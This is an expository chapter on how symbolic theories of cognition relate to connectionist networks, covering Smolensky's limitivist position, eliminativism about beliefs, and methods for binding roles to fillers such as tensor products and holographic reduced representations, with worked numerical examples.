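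## Implementation, approximation or elimination: how the two accounts could fit together

The circuit network's answers satisfy Ohm's law if it has unlimited time and a well-posed problem, but sometimes violate it otherwise. This could mean that the network follows the law imperfectly, that the law is a good approximation to what the network does, or that the law plays no part in explaining the network's behavior. The same three interpretations are possible for the mind if networks produce intuition. Several commentators on *On the proper treatment of connectionism* thought Smolensky had to side with either those who wanted networks to run symbolic programs or those who wanted to abolish symbols. In his published reply, he rejected both positions and defined his own more precisely than he had in the article.

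### Implementation and refinement

Suppose two theories describe the same system, one at a fine scale and one at a coarse scale. The fine-scale theory might be the equations for a computer's circuits, and the coarse one a program in Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial intelligence. The fine-scale theory implements the coarse one if its truth guarantees that the coarse theory is exactly true. Anyone who knows that the circuits work as designed can conclude from that alone that the program's variables exist and change as the program specifies.

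Refinement is a weaker relation. It holds if the fine-scale laws imply that the coarse laws are approximately true within a certain range of circumstances. A proof, or at least an argument, has to show why the coarse laws work as well as they do, so a chance resemblance doesn't count.

Smolensky applied this to an example from Touretzky's commentary, a thermostat that bounces briefly when the temperature crosses its setting. Because of the bouncing, the rule that the heating is on below the setting and off above it is not exactly true. Smolensky would look for equations that account for the bouncing and derive the rule from them as an approximation. The derivation would also show how long the bouncing obscures the rule and when the rule fails completely, for example when the temperature changes too fast for the thermostat to settle.

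Smolensky's main comparison is with physics. Newton's mechanics assumes rigid bodies with exact positions and speeds, but according to quantum theory no such bodies exist. If quantum theory is true, Newton's theory is strictly false, and Smolensky calls symbolic and connectionist accounts incompatible in this sense. But physicists can show that Newton's laws are nearly right for heavy, slow objects, and can calculate how the errors grow outside that range. For an object at 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is too low by less than one part in ten thousand. At half the speed of light, it is too low by about 19%.

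Nobody explains the collapse of a bridge with quantum theory, and Smolensky drew a general principle from this. He argued that if a fine-scale theory shows that a coarser one is approximately valid in some range, scientists may use the coarser theory to explain events in that range. For most of those events, they will have no other explanation available.

Symbolic accounts of a network become exact as certain quantities approach their extremes. If stored patterns don't overlap, a Hebbian memory returns each one unchanged, like a list of separate entries. The circuit network's success rate approaches 100% as slower cooling gives it more time to settle. Adding units also brings a network closer to the symbolic account, because it weakens the crosstalk among a given number of random patterns. Smolensky also lists stronger connections, which turn soft constraints into hard ones, and longer learning.

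Real networks never reach these limits, so someone has to work out for each network how good the symbolic approximation is. Smolensky could do this for the circuit network because he had built it from the circuit laws. In 1988 no network handled language well, so no one could try the same thing for language.

### Five positions on symbolic laws

In his reply, Smolensky ordered the possible views from those that give symbolic theories no scientific standing to those that treat them as exactly true.

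| Position | Laws about concepts and symbols | Laws about units and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neural eliminativist | Folklore | There are none |
| Connectionist eliminativist | Folklore | Exact for all of cognition |
| Limitivist | Approximately correct | Exact for all of cognition |
| Revisionist | Exact, once revised | Exact for the part of the mind that is a network |
| Implementationalist | Exact | Exact, but irrelevant to the mind's basic design |

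Neural eliminativists accept only models of real neurons. Smolensky thought the commentary by Freeman, who studied the sense of smell in rabbits, sounded eliminativist. He replied that Freeman would find such talk harder to accept if he were modelling language. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued for connectionist eliminativism. Smolensky calls his own view "limitivist" because the symbolic laws emerge in the limits just described.

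Lloyd was the most explicit revisionist among the commentators, and valued networks mainly as a way to develop better theories of concepts. Schneider and the team of Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang favoured a partnership in which a symbolic system uses networks for the basic functions they do well. Pinker and Prince had raised the possibility that learning how networks carry out symbolic operations might change the symbolic theories themselves, but Smolensky knew of no proposal for how this would work. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks could at most implement symbol processing, and Smolensky considered Touretzky's models the closest anyone had come to such an implementation.

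Touretzky read Smolensky's article as a statement of eliminativism, while another commentator, Hanson, read it as a strong form of implementationalism. Smolensky attributed these readings to what he called the Extremist Fallacy, the assumption that only the two extremes are viable, so anyone who rejects one must either accept the other or be confused. Quantum theory neither implements Newton's mechanics nor makes it useless, so the physics comparison shows that a middle position is possible, though it doesn't show that the mind is a case of it.

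The positions also lead to different research. Suppose a symbolic program models how people understand sentences. Someone who wants a partnership would rewrite the program to use a network for memory. An implementationalist would break it down into its simplest operations and build a network for each. Smolensky would first find out which aspects of human performance the program captures and which ideas make that possible. He would then look for a natural way to realize those ideas in a network, hoping to also explain what the program misses. For example, an implementationalist might build a network version of pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find an item. Smolensky would start from a content-addressable memory, where items have no addresses.

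### A production system made of units

A production system is a program of if-then rules that act on a working memory, a small store of current facts. Many symbolic models of thinking take this form. In *Symbols Among the Neurons*, Touretzky and Hinton described a network that ran a production system, partly in reply to critics who thought networks were not powerful enough for symbolic reasoning. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) later gave a full account of a version whose rules contain a variable.

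Each fact is a triple of letters, such as (F A B). An alphabet of 25 letters allows 15,625 triples, but the working memory has only 2,000 units. It uses coarse coding, with triples in place of points on a plane. Each unit has three lists of six letters, one for each position in a triple, and covers the 216 triples that can be made from its lists. To store a triple, the system turns on every unit that covers it, which is about 28 units on average, or (6/25)³ × 2,000.

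Similar triples share units. If a unit covers (F A B), its third list contains B and five of the other 24 letters, so the chance that it also covers (F A D) is 5/24. Storing (F A B) therefore turns on about six of the units for (F A D), and storing (F C D) turns on about six more. When the simulated memory held both, 11 of the 27 units for (F A D) were on, or about 40%, compared with 100% for the stored triples. An observer who counts a triple as present if at least 75% of its units are on would classify all three correctly.

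The memory has no fixed capacity. It could hold about 20 random triples before some absent triple had 75% of its units on. When the stored triples differed in only one letter, five were enough to turn on 86% of an absent triple's units. Deleting a triple means turning off its units, which also weakens similar triples that share them. Deleting three triples very similar to a stored one left it with only about half its units on.

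A typical rule adds (G *x* P) and deletes (*x* R *x*) if the memory contains (*x* A B) and (*x* C D), where *x* is the same letter in both. The variable makes matching difficult because a network that checked the two conditions separately would accept (F A B) together with (G C D).

Touretzky and Hinton used four more groups of units to find a match. Two groups, with 2,000 units each, select the triples that satisfy the two conditions. They receive input from the working memory, but their units inhibit one another so strongly that only about 28 can stay on in each group, enough to represent one triple. The third group has 40 units for every rule. The fourth has 333 units for the value of *x*. Each of these units supports three letters, so about 40 units support any one letter.

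Connections between these groups run in both directions. If (F A B) becomes active in the first condition group, it supports rules that begin with (*x* A B) and the units for F. The units for F then support triples that begin with F in both condition groups. Touretzky and Hinton chose the weights so that energy is lowest when one rule, one letter and two stored triples are consistent with one another. As in the circuit network, units turn on and off partly at random and the temperature falls during the search, so the network can try many combinations before it settles on one.

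The network may still settle on an incomplete match, such as (F A B) with (G C D), in which neither F nor G has full support. Raising the thresholds of all the matching units reveals the error, because the poorly supported units turn off and remove support from others until none is left on, whereas a complete match survives. The rule units then act on the working memory through connections that are open only at this moment, and the units for *x* select the triples to add or delete.

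The system ran a loop of six rules overnight and applied rules more than 1,000 times without an error. A slightly modified version ran the largest set, which had 17 rules. The search for a matching rule could fail when several rules nearly matched. For example, if four rules all began with a condition that the triple (M J J) satisfied, they jointly kept that triple active and could prevent the network from finding the one rule that matched completely.

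Touretzky and Hinton concluded that distributed networks can process symbols. They acknowledged that critics could say they had "merely implemented a very simple production system in peculiarly inefficient way". They hoped that later versions would apply the best available rule when none fitted exactly, which standard production systems could not do.

By Smolensky's definitions, however, even this network is not strictly an implementation. In the symbolic program, a triple is either in memory or not, regardless of what else is stored. In the network, similar triples blur together, and a search can fail even when a rule applies. An ordinary computer can also run out of memory, but it doesn't store an item less reliably because the item resembles others. The relation between program and network is much closer to refinement, because the program describes the network accurately only while the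 memory is fairly empty and its contents are not too alike, and the size of the errors can be calculated from how much the triples' representations overlap.

An implementationalist could treat these errors as defects that more units would reduce. The better test is whether people make similar errors. Touretzky and Hinton took the limits of human short-term memory as a sign that it may also use distributed representations, but they did not compare their network's errors with people's. They also noted that the network can apply only one rule at a time, because it links a value of *x* to a rule by having both active at once. Newell had suggested that binding variables may be one reason people have to think in sequence. If so, the network's design would explain a constraint that a symbolic theory has to assume.

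### Shared weights and single beliefs

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, his commentary on Smolensky, Stich preferred a different comparison from physics. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained heat as the effect of a fluid called caloric. The theory made increasingly accurate predictions for many years, but the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, made better ones, and scientists concluded that caloric does not exist. A better theory does not always rule out the old theory's objects. Copernicus, for example, corrected earlier ideas about the planets without showing that planets don't exist. Stich thought the old objects survive if the new theory contains anything similar enough to count as the same thing, which he admitted is a matter of judgment.

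Stich thought that science would discard symbols, as it had discarded caloric. In a symbolic model, a person who stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante adds a "not" to a stored expression. Retraining a network to give the opposite answer changes weights throughout it, and he saw no stable group of units or weights that could count as the old expression.

Smolensky replied that the kinetic theory is a classic example of a fine-scale theory that vindicated a coarse one, because it explained why the laws of thermodynamics hold. Stich's own account of the history supports Smolensky: Sadi Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics in the 1820s, and the law survived after physicists abandoned that idea. Smolensky accepted that symbols would lose the solid, separate existence they have in programs and become more abstract, emerging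 from the interaction of units. He and Stich therefore agreed about much of what networks contain, but disagreed about whether any of it should be called a "symbol".

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, extended the argument about the symbols of cognitive science to ordinary beliefs. They claimed that if distributed networks of a certain kind turn out to be the best models of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They did not argue that such networks are the best models.

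The argument starts from the ordinary assumption that someone can forget one thing, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator, without forgetting anything else. People also assume that a belief can affect what someone thinks or does on one occasion but not on another. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. People assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, even if nobody knows it.

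Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it had been trained on neither. The network stores its knowledge in 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the input of the hidden and output units. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number helps to store many statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

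Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new statement, whereas in a symbolic memory one could point to the new entry. They also found nothing, in terms of units and weights, that all networks storing "Dogs have fur" have in common, although everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind. The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because networks trained on identical statements usually end up with different weights if they start from different random ones.

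Some critics suggested that a belief is the pattern of activation across the four hidden units when the network receives a statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern lasts only as long as the input, while people keep their beliefs for years, even when not using them. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another was inactive.

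They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if such networks turned out to store statements separately in some way nobody had noticed. This is possible even when the statements share weights. The weights of a Hebbian memory are a sum of traces, one for each pattern, and subtracting one trace removes only that pattern. If the patterns are orthogonal, only the trace of the presented pattern affects the output. Back-propagation through hidden units provides no ready-made division of the weights into traces, so someone would have to find one. Researchers have since located and edited individual facts in language models, which is at least the kind of evidence that could show separate storage.

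The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that does not require separate parts. On this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would have phoned without believing that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objected that the test fails when a second belief is in reserve. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly rule out his belief about the train as a cause. This is a familiar difficulty for any account that defines causes by what would have happened without them, including accounts of physical events such as falling rocks.

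*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* questions whether the networks imply that everyday psychology is false. Tables and chairs are not among the objects of quantum physics, but this does not mean that they don't exist. Similarly, a theory of memory might contain nothing that matches a belief without showing that people have no beliefs.

By then Stich had found a deeper problem with the argument. Even if everyday psychology is wrong about much of what beliefs do, beliefs might still exist, because people can be badly mistaken about something real. To conclude that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist needs to know how wrong a theory can be about a thing and still refer to it. Stich came to think that there is no correct answer in cases like this one, so the claim that beliefs do not exist is probably neither true nor false.

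### Objections to the middle position

Van Gulick doubted that it matters which level has the exact laws. He thought it more important to find the level with powerful generalizations, which may be the coarser one. The laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are less exact than those governing its molecules, but they explain so much because they hold for many different arrangements of molecules. Smolensky replied that both questions matter. If the exact laws are about symbols, researchers should build networks that carry out symbolic operations. If they are about units, researchers need to find new forms for ideas such as memory and sentence structure.

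Smolensky nevertheless conceded much of Van Gulick's point in a footnote. He wrote that a coarse theory has priority in explaining most events within the range where it is approximately valid. He called the account in terms of units complete only in the sense that its laws apply everywhere in principle, as those of quantum theory do. The dispute is then about the range in which symbolic theory is approximately valid. Smolensky thought that this range included conscious reasoning and idealized competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, but not the details of intuitive performance.

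The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued that if symbols emerge from a network, they are real. A person enters into a contract by signing a name, and the contract is as real as the signature. The brain might similarly manipulate symbols by doing numerical computation. It could be a symbolic system even if symbolic theories were only approximately true of it, because a thing can belong to a kind without fully matching the ideal that defines the kind. Higher-level descriptions can also explain lower-level events. For example, a child moves a hand, a head and a mouth in a certain sequence because the child is eating jelly with a spoon.

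Smolensky agreed that symbols cannot both emerge and not exist. The contract puzzled him, however. A signature has its effects because people recognize it and act on it, and he could not see what would recognize patterns inside a network. Touretzky and Hinton's rule units come close to doing this, since they respond to the patterns for particular triples and change the memory accordingly.

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine thought the middle position would turn out to be one of the extremes. If symbols and their structure help to explain what a network does, the network implements them, and if they don't, connectionism eliminates them. Smolensky answered that this leaves out approximate explanation. A network's patterns for coffee in different contexts are not identical, but they may be similar enough to play nearly the same role as a program's identical symbols for coffee.

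Dietrich and Fields saw no incompatibility between the two accounts if one merely approximates the other. They also argued that an exact theory of concepts must exist in principle. Smolensky replied that he had claimed only that such a theory would be too unwieldy for building models and explaining behaviour. He added that the match between patterns and concepts is itself imprecise.

These answers show that the middle position is coherent. To show that it is true of language, Smolensky would have to derive a symbolic theory, as an approximation, from the workings of a network. To do that, he first needed a way to represent the structure of a sentence as a pattern of activity.

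## Encoding structure with roles and fillers

The simplest way to turn a sentence into one pattern is to add up the patterns for its words. Suppose John is (1, 1, 0), loves is (1, 0, 1) and Mary is (0, 1, 1). The sum is (2, 2, 2) in any order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same pattern. This is the same binding problem as before, with words instead of dots. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that addition fails wherever arrangement matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

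Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general solution, which he began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He described a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*, and the whole structure is

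$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is a table of every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. In a network, each cell of the table is a binding unit, which multiplies the activation of one filler unit by that of one role unit. The same binding units hold the sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs.

### Two sentences worked out

Let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. (Including it would take a third role.) With one row for each entry of the filler, "John loves Mary" is

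$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.8&-0.6\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.4&0.2\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first table is John as agent and the second is Mary as patient. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors in the other combination:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.8&-0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\1.4&0.2\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

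The two sentences now have different patterns. Taking the dot product of each row with the agent's role vector, an operation Smolensky called unbinding, recovers the agent. For "John loves Mary", the dot products are 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which give (1, 1, 0), the vector for John. The same calculation on the other table gives (0, 1, 1), the vector for Mary.

Unbinding also works from a filler to its role, but the result here is inexact because the vectors for John and Mary overlap. Multiplying the first table by John's vector gives (2, 1), which is twice the agent role plus the patient role. The agent part is correct, and the patient part is crosstalk from Mary.

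Overlapping roles cause the same problem. If the agent's role vector stays at (0.6, 0.8) but the patient's becomes (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6. The table for "John loves Mary" then has the rows (0.6, 0.8), (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by the agent's role vector gives (1, 1.6, 0.6), which is John's vector plus 0.6 times Mary's.

A different vector removes this error. The dot product of (0, 1.25) with the agent role is 1, and with the patient role it is 0. Multiplying the table by (0, 1.25) therefore gives (1, 1, 0), which is exactly the vector for John. Smolensky proved that such an unbinding vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles.

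The table is identical to the weight matrix the Hebb rule would produce by associating each role with its filler, and its errors have the same source. But its numbers are activations instead of weights, so other parts of the network can process the whole sentence as a pattern.

### What distributed roles gain

If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the table would hold the agent and the second the patient. Each role would then have its own slot, as in most earlier networks that represented structured items. Smolensky showed that several other codes fit the same scheme, including the triples of sounds in the past tense model and Touretzky and Hinton's triples of letters, the latter with most of the binding units removed.

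Orthogonal distributed roles require the same number of units as separate slots. They are a rotation of the slots, and a network of purely linear units behaves the same way with either, apart from the effects of damage and learning. Distributed roles have an advantage when roles outnumber dimensions. A network with four slots can't store a fifth filler without dropping something, but one with overlapping roles can add it with a little more crosstalk.

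Smolensky calculated how fast the crosstalk grows for random role vectors of length 1. With 100 dimensions, the average overlap between two roles is about 0.08. If a structure contains 13 or 14 pairs, the total size of the intrusions into one answer equals the size of the correct filler. He called this estimate very conservative, because intrusions of opposite sign partly cancel.

Binding fillers to agent and patient roles preserves who does what to whom in a single sentence, but not when two sentences are stored together. Adding the tables for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue" gives the same total as adding those for "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary". One remedy is to use more specific roles, so that John fills the role of "one who loves Mary". The role is then itself a structure, and the binding is a product of three vectors, for John, loves and Mary.

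### Trees within trees

Linguists usually represent a sentence as a tree, in which phrases contain smaller phrases. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, needed only two basic roles for this, the left part and the right part of a branching point. A tree with left part *p* and right part *q* is

$$s = p \otimes r_L + q \otimes r_R$$

Either part may be a tree. For example, the tree [A [B C]] has A on the left and the smaller tree [B C] on the right. The smaller tree is B ⊗ *r_L* + C ⊗ *r_R*, and substituting it for *q* gives

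$$s = A \otimes r_L + B \otimes r_L \otimes r_R + C \otimes r_R \otimes r_R$$

The network multiplies each item by one role vector for every step between the item and the top of the tree. Products at different depths have different sizes, so the network keeps them in separate groups of units.

These products need many units to represent deep trees, and Legendre and colleagues conceded that exact representation of deep structure "does not come cheap". With three numbers for each word and two for each role, the items at depth *d* take 3 × 2^*d* units, and all depths down to *D* take 3(2^(*D*+1) − 1). That is 93 units for a depth of four, 6,141 for ten and about 6.3 million for 20. A full tree would use all these units, because the number of possible positions also doubles with each level, but sentences seldom fill their trees. A sentence that always branches to the right can reach a depth of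 20 with 21 words, while the network has room for more than a million words at that depth alone.

### Changing a whole structure in one step

In a symbolic program, turning "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" means reading out the two names and writing them back in the opposite places. A network can do it with one multiplication. Multiply the agent's role vector, as a column, by the patient's, as a row. Do the same with the roles exchanged, and add the two results:

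$$\begin{pmatrix}0.48&-0.36\\0.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.64\\-0.36&-0.48\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.28\\0.28&-0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the agent and patient roles. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8), the first row of the table for "John loves Mary", by the matrix gives (0.8, −0.6), the first row of the table for "Mary loves John". The other two rows also come out right. The matrix contains nothing about John or Mary, so it works for any pair of names, including names the network has never represented.

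Legendre and colleagues used this method on active and passive sentences. Their network received the tree of a sentence such as "All connectionists are feared by Minsky" and produced a tree for its meaning, with the verb first, then the agent, then the patient. Multiplying by one matrix extracts the left part of a tree, and multiplying by another extracts the right part. Joining two parts takes two more matrices. Transforming a passive sentence takes a long series of these steps. Because each step is a matrix multiplication, the modellers could combine the series in advance into one matrix that performs the whole transformation.

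Active sentences need a different matrix because their agent comes first. A small extra circuit checked the position where a passive sentence has its auxiliary verb and switched on the appropriate matrix. This choice was the only nonlinear step. The network handled any noun phrases that fitted within a depth of four, without first taking them apart. Critics had said that only language-like representations, in which the parts of a structure are literally present, could support such processing. Legendre and colleagues considered the network a counterexample, but the critics did not accept that its superimposed parts were real constituents.

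The designers worked out both matrices by hand, so the network shows that distributed patterns can support operations on structure, but not that a network would learn to perform them. Some connectionists thought that the right learning rule would make any theory of representation unnecessary. Smolensky replied that the learning rules of the time were too weak for language. He added that even if a network learned to represent sentences, someone would still have to explain how, and that simply observing networks had explained very little.

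### Holographic reduced representations

Tony Plate wanted nested structures whose vectors never grow. In the method that Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes, the product of two vectors with *n* numbers each is another vector with *n* numbers. The operation is called circular convolution:

$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, x_{j-k}$$

where *c* is the role, *x* is the filler, and a subscript below zero wraps around to the end of the list. With three numbers in each vector, the first number of the result is *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₁*x*₂ + *c*₂*x*₁. The tensor product would keep all nine products in separate cells, whereas circular convolution adds them up in three groups of three.

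One recovers a filler by convolving the result with a rearranged copy of the role vector, in which the first number stays in place and the others are in reverse order. If the numbers in the vectors are random, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/*n*, this gives the filler plus noise. A second memory, which stores every item separately, then compares the noisy vector with each one and returns the closest match.

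Plate tested this with vectors of 512 numbers. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" was the sum of a vector for eating, the agent role convolved with Mark, and the object role convolved with the fish, scaled to a length of about 1. When he extracted the agent, the dot product of the result with Mark's vector was 0.62. The next highest were 0.47 for John and 0.41 for Paul, whose vectors share features with Mark's because all three are people. For a randomly chosen set of vectors, he estimated the chance of picking Mark over three other people at 99.6% or more. With 100 other people, it would be about 98.4%.

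The sentence can also fill a role in a larger one, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", which still takes 512 numbers. Extracting the eater directly from the larger sentence gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, a narrow margin. It is safer to extract the inner sentence first, replace it with the clean stored copy, and extract the eater from that, but this works only if the second memory already contains the inner sentence.

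A tensor product of two 512-number vectors would have 262,144 numbers, and a product of three would have about 134 million. Circular convolution is also quick to compute, taking a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*. But each vector can hold only a little information. Plate estimated that 512 numbers could comfortably store three pairs of items chosen from 1,024, or about 60 bits. He recommended the method for small, cohesive chunks rather than long lists. The order of multiplication makes no difference in circular convolution, so the agent of an object can also be confused with the object of an agent when a sentence contains another sentence with the same roles. Variants that rearrange the numbers before multiplying avoid this confusion.

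Comparisons between the two methods depend on the size of the vectors. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tested both as approximations to the vectors in trained networks. With role and filler vectors of 20 numbers, the tensor product worked and circular convolution did not. But the tensor product of two such vectors has 400 numbers, while their circular convolution has 20. With vectors of 60 numbers, circular convolution worked for one of two suitable sets of roles.

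### Learning to compress trees

Jordan Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes his recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns its own way to pack a tree into a fixed number of units. One set of weights compresses two patterns of *k* numbers into a single pattern of *k* numbers, and another set reconstructs the original two. To store [D [A N]], the phrase structure of "the old dog", the network first compresses the patterns for the adjective and noun, then compresses the result together with the pattern for the determiner. Back-propagation trains both sets of weights so that the network reproduces its input, and the compressed patterns used as input for later steps change as the weights do.

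After training on seven trees, a network with ten hidden units could represent only 32 new ones. A larger network stored sentences such as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John" as patterns of 16 numbers. Pollack then trained a separate network to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" into the pattern for "Y loved X". Each position could hold one of four names, which made 16 cases. He trained the network on 12, and it got the other four right.

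In a similar experiment, David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed active sentences into passive ones. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, the transformation worked perfectly on new sentences if the memory had first learned to compress all the sentences. When the memory was trained on only a sample, it had trouble encoding and decoding the rest. The paper attributes this trouble to the patterns chosen for the words and reports perfect generalization with better patterns.

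These experiments show that a network can learn compressed patterns and change their structure without unpacking them. Unlike the tensor product, the method is not guaranteed to work on new trees. Plate complained that learning was slow and that success with new structures varied widely.

### Binding by synchronous firing

A network can also bind roles to fillers by timing, without multiplication. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John and agent fire together, then the units for Mary and patient, and the cycle repeats. "Mary loves John" uses the same units in different pairs. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the brain binds features this way, and in 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde built a model of rapid reasoning on the same principle.

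This needs no binding units, so the network can represent new combinations without adding any. The number of moments the network can distinguish in one cycle limits how many groups of units it can keep separate. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each group needs five milliseconds to itself, the cycle can hold five groups. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggested that this limit may explain why people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

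Several facts about the same relation are hard to represent at once. In both "John loves Mary and Mary loves John" and "John loves John and Mary loves Mary", John and Mary each fire with both agent and patient. The network needs a second copy of the units for "loves" to distinguish the two. Nested sentences are also difficult, because a moment in the cycle has no parts. Since the binding lasts only as long as the firing, long-term memory has to store it in some other form. In 1994 Bruce Tesar and Smolensky pointed out that synchronous firing is a kind of tensor product, in which each moment in the cycle acts as one of the vectors.

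| Method | How it binds | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other | Size multiplies with each level of nesting | Exact if the role vectors are independent |
| Circular convolution | Adds the same products into *n* groups | Fixed size, plus a separate memory of all items | Noisy, and worse for deeper items |
| Recursive auto-associative memory | Learned compression | Fixed size, but slow training | Good on trained trees, variable on new ones |
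| Synchronous firing | Timing | No binding units, but only a few moments per cycle | Reliable for a few simple facts |

### Networks designed around roles and fillers

In Smolensky's original work, the modeller chose the role and filler vectors. Later researchers built networks that represent roles and fillers separately but learn the vectors by back-propagation. In 2017 Hamid Palangi and colleagues built one that answers questions about a passage of text, selecting a role and a filler for each word. It did about as well as a leading system of the time, and many of the roles it learned corresponded to grammatical categories, which made the network easier to interpret.

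Imanol Schlag and Jürgen Schmidhuber used tensor products in 2018 to store facts from short stories in a rapidly changing matrix. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes a later design that added a similar mechanism to a transformer's attention. Each attention head multiplies the vector it retrieves, entry by entry, by a role vector, which keeps only the diagonal of the full tensor product. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that this design generalizes better, including on mathematics problems outside the range of the training examples.

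The Differentiable Tree Machine, which Paul Soulos and colleagues presented in 2023, is closest to the network for passive sentences. It uses the same matrices to take trees apart and join them, but learns which operations to apply and in what order. On artificial tasks that required new combinations of familiar parts, it scored 100%, while ordinary transformers and other standard networks scored below 30%. A 2024 version stores only the filled positions of each tree, which saves much of the memory that deep nesting would otherwise require. The tasks suited the design because each required turning one tree into another, and the operations for doing so were built in.

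Separate vectors for roles and fillers can also reduce the number of weights. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained small networks to decode the board position in Othello from the activity of a transformer that predicts moves. A standard design has a separate vector for each of the three possible states of every square, which takes 98,304 weights for the 64 squares. A design with one role vector for each square and one filler vector for each state reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights.

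A network with one vector for each word and one for each role can also represent combinations that never occurred in training. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, it needs 10,020 vectors instead of 200,000, and it can represent a word it has seen only as an object as a subject by combining the word's vector with the subject role's vector. McCoy and colleagues tested this with a tensor product model trained to imitate the internal vectors of a language model. The word "scientist" appeared in the training sentences but never as the subject, and the model still produced accurate vectors for sentences in which it was.

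## Whether distributed patterns have real constituents

A single matrix can turn the pattern for "John loves Mary" into the pattern for "Mary loves John", whatever vectors stand for the two names. It is less clear whether the names are parts of these patterns in the way that the word "John" is part of the written sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought has features that only representations with real parts can explain. In their view, networks without such parts are wrong as theories of the mind, and networks with them only implement a symbol system. Smolensky and his critics argued over this dilemma for most of the following decade.

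### What a system without parts would allow

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a network and a Classical machine that both infer A from "A&B". In the network, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". In the Classical machine, the expression "A&B" appears on a tape, and the machine copies out its first half. The written expression contains an "A", but the "A&B" node does not, because its label is only a note for human readers and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it makes no difference whether a node is one unit or a pattern over many.

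Their first premise is that thought is productive, meaning that a person can in principle have an unlimited number of different thoughts. A finite mind can do this only by building thoughts from a stock of parts. It also needs a memory that can grow without changing the program. Lengthening a Turing machine's tape leaves the machine the same, but adding units to a network also adds connections, which changes what the network computes.

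Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that people have such an unlimited capacity, citing the trouble everyone has with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this shows only that some nested sentences are hard, since nobody struggles with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", however long it goes on. But no one understands more than a finite number of sentences, so the premise that the capacity is unlimited rests on an idealization, and Fodor and Pylyshyn chose not to depend on it.

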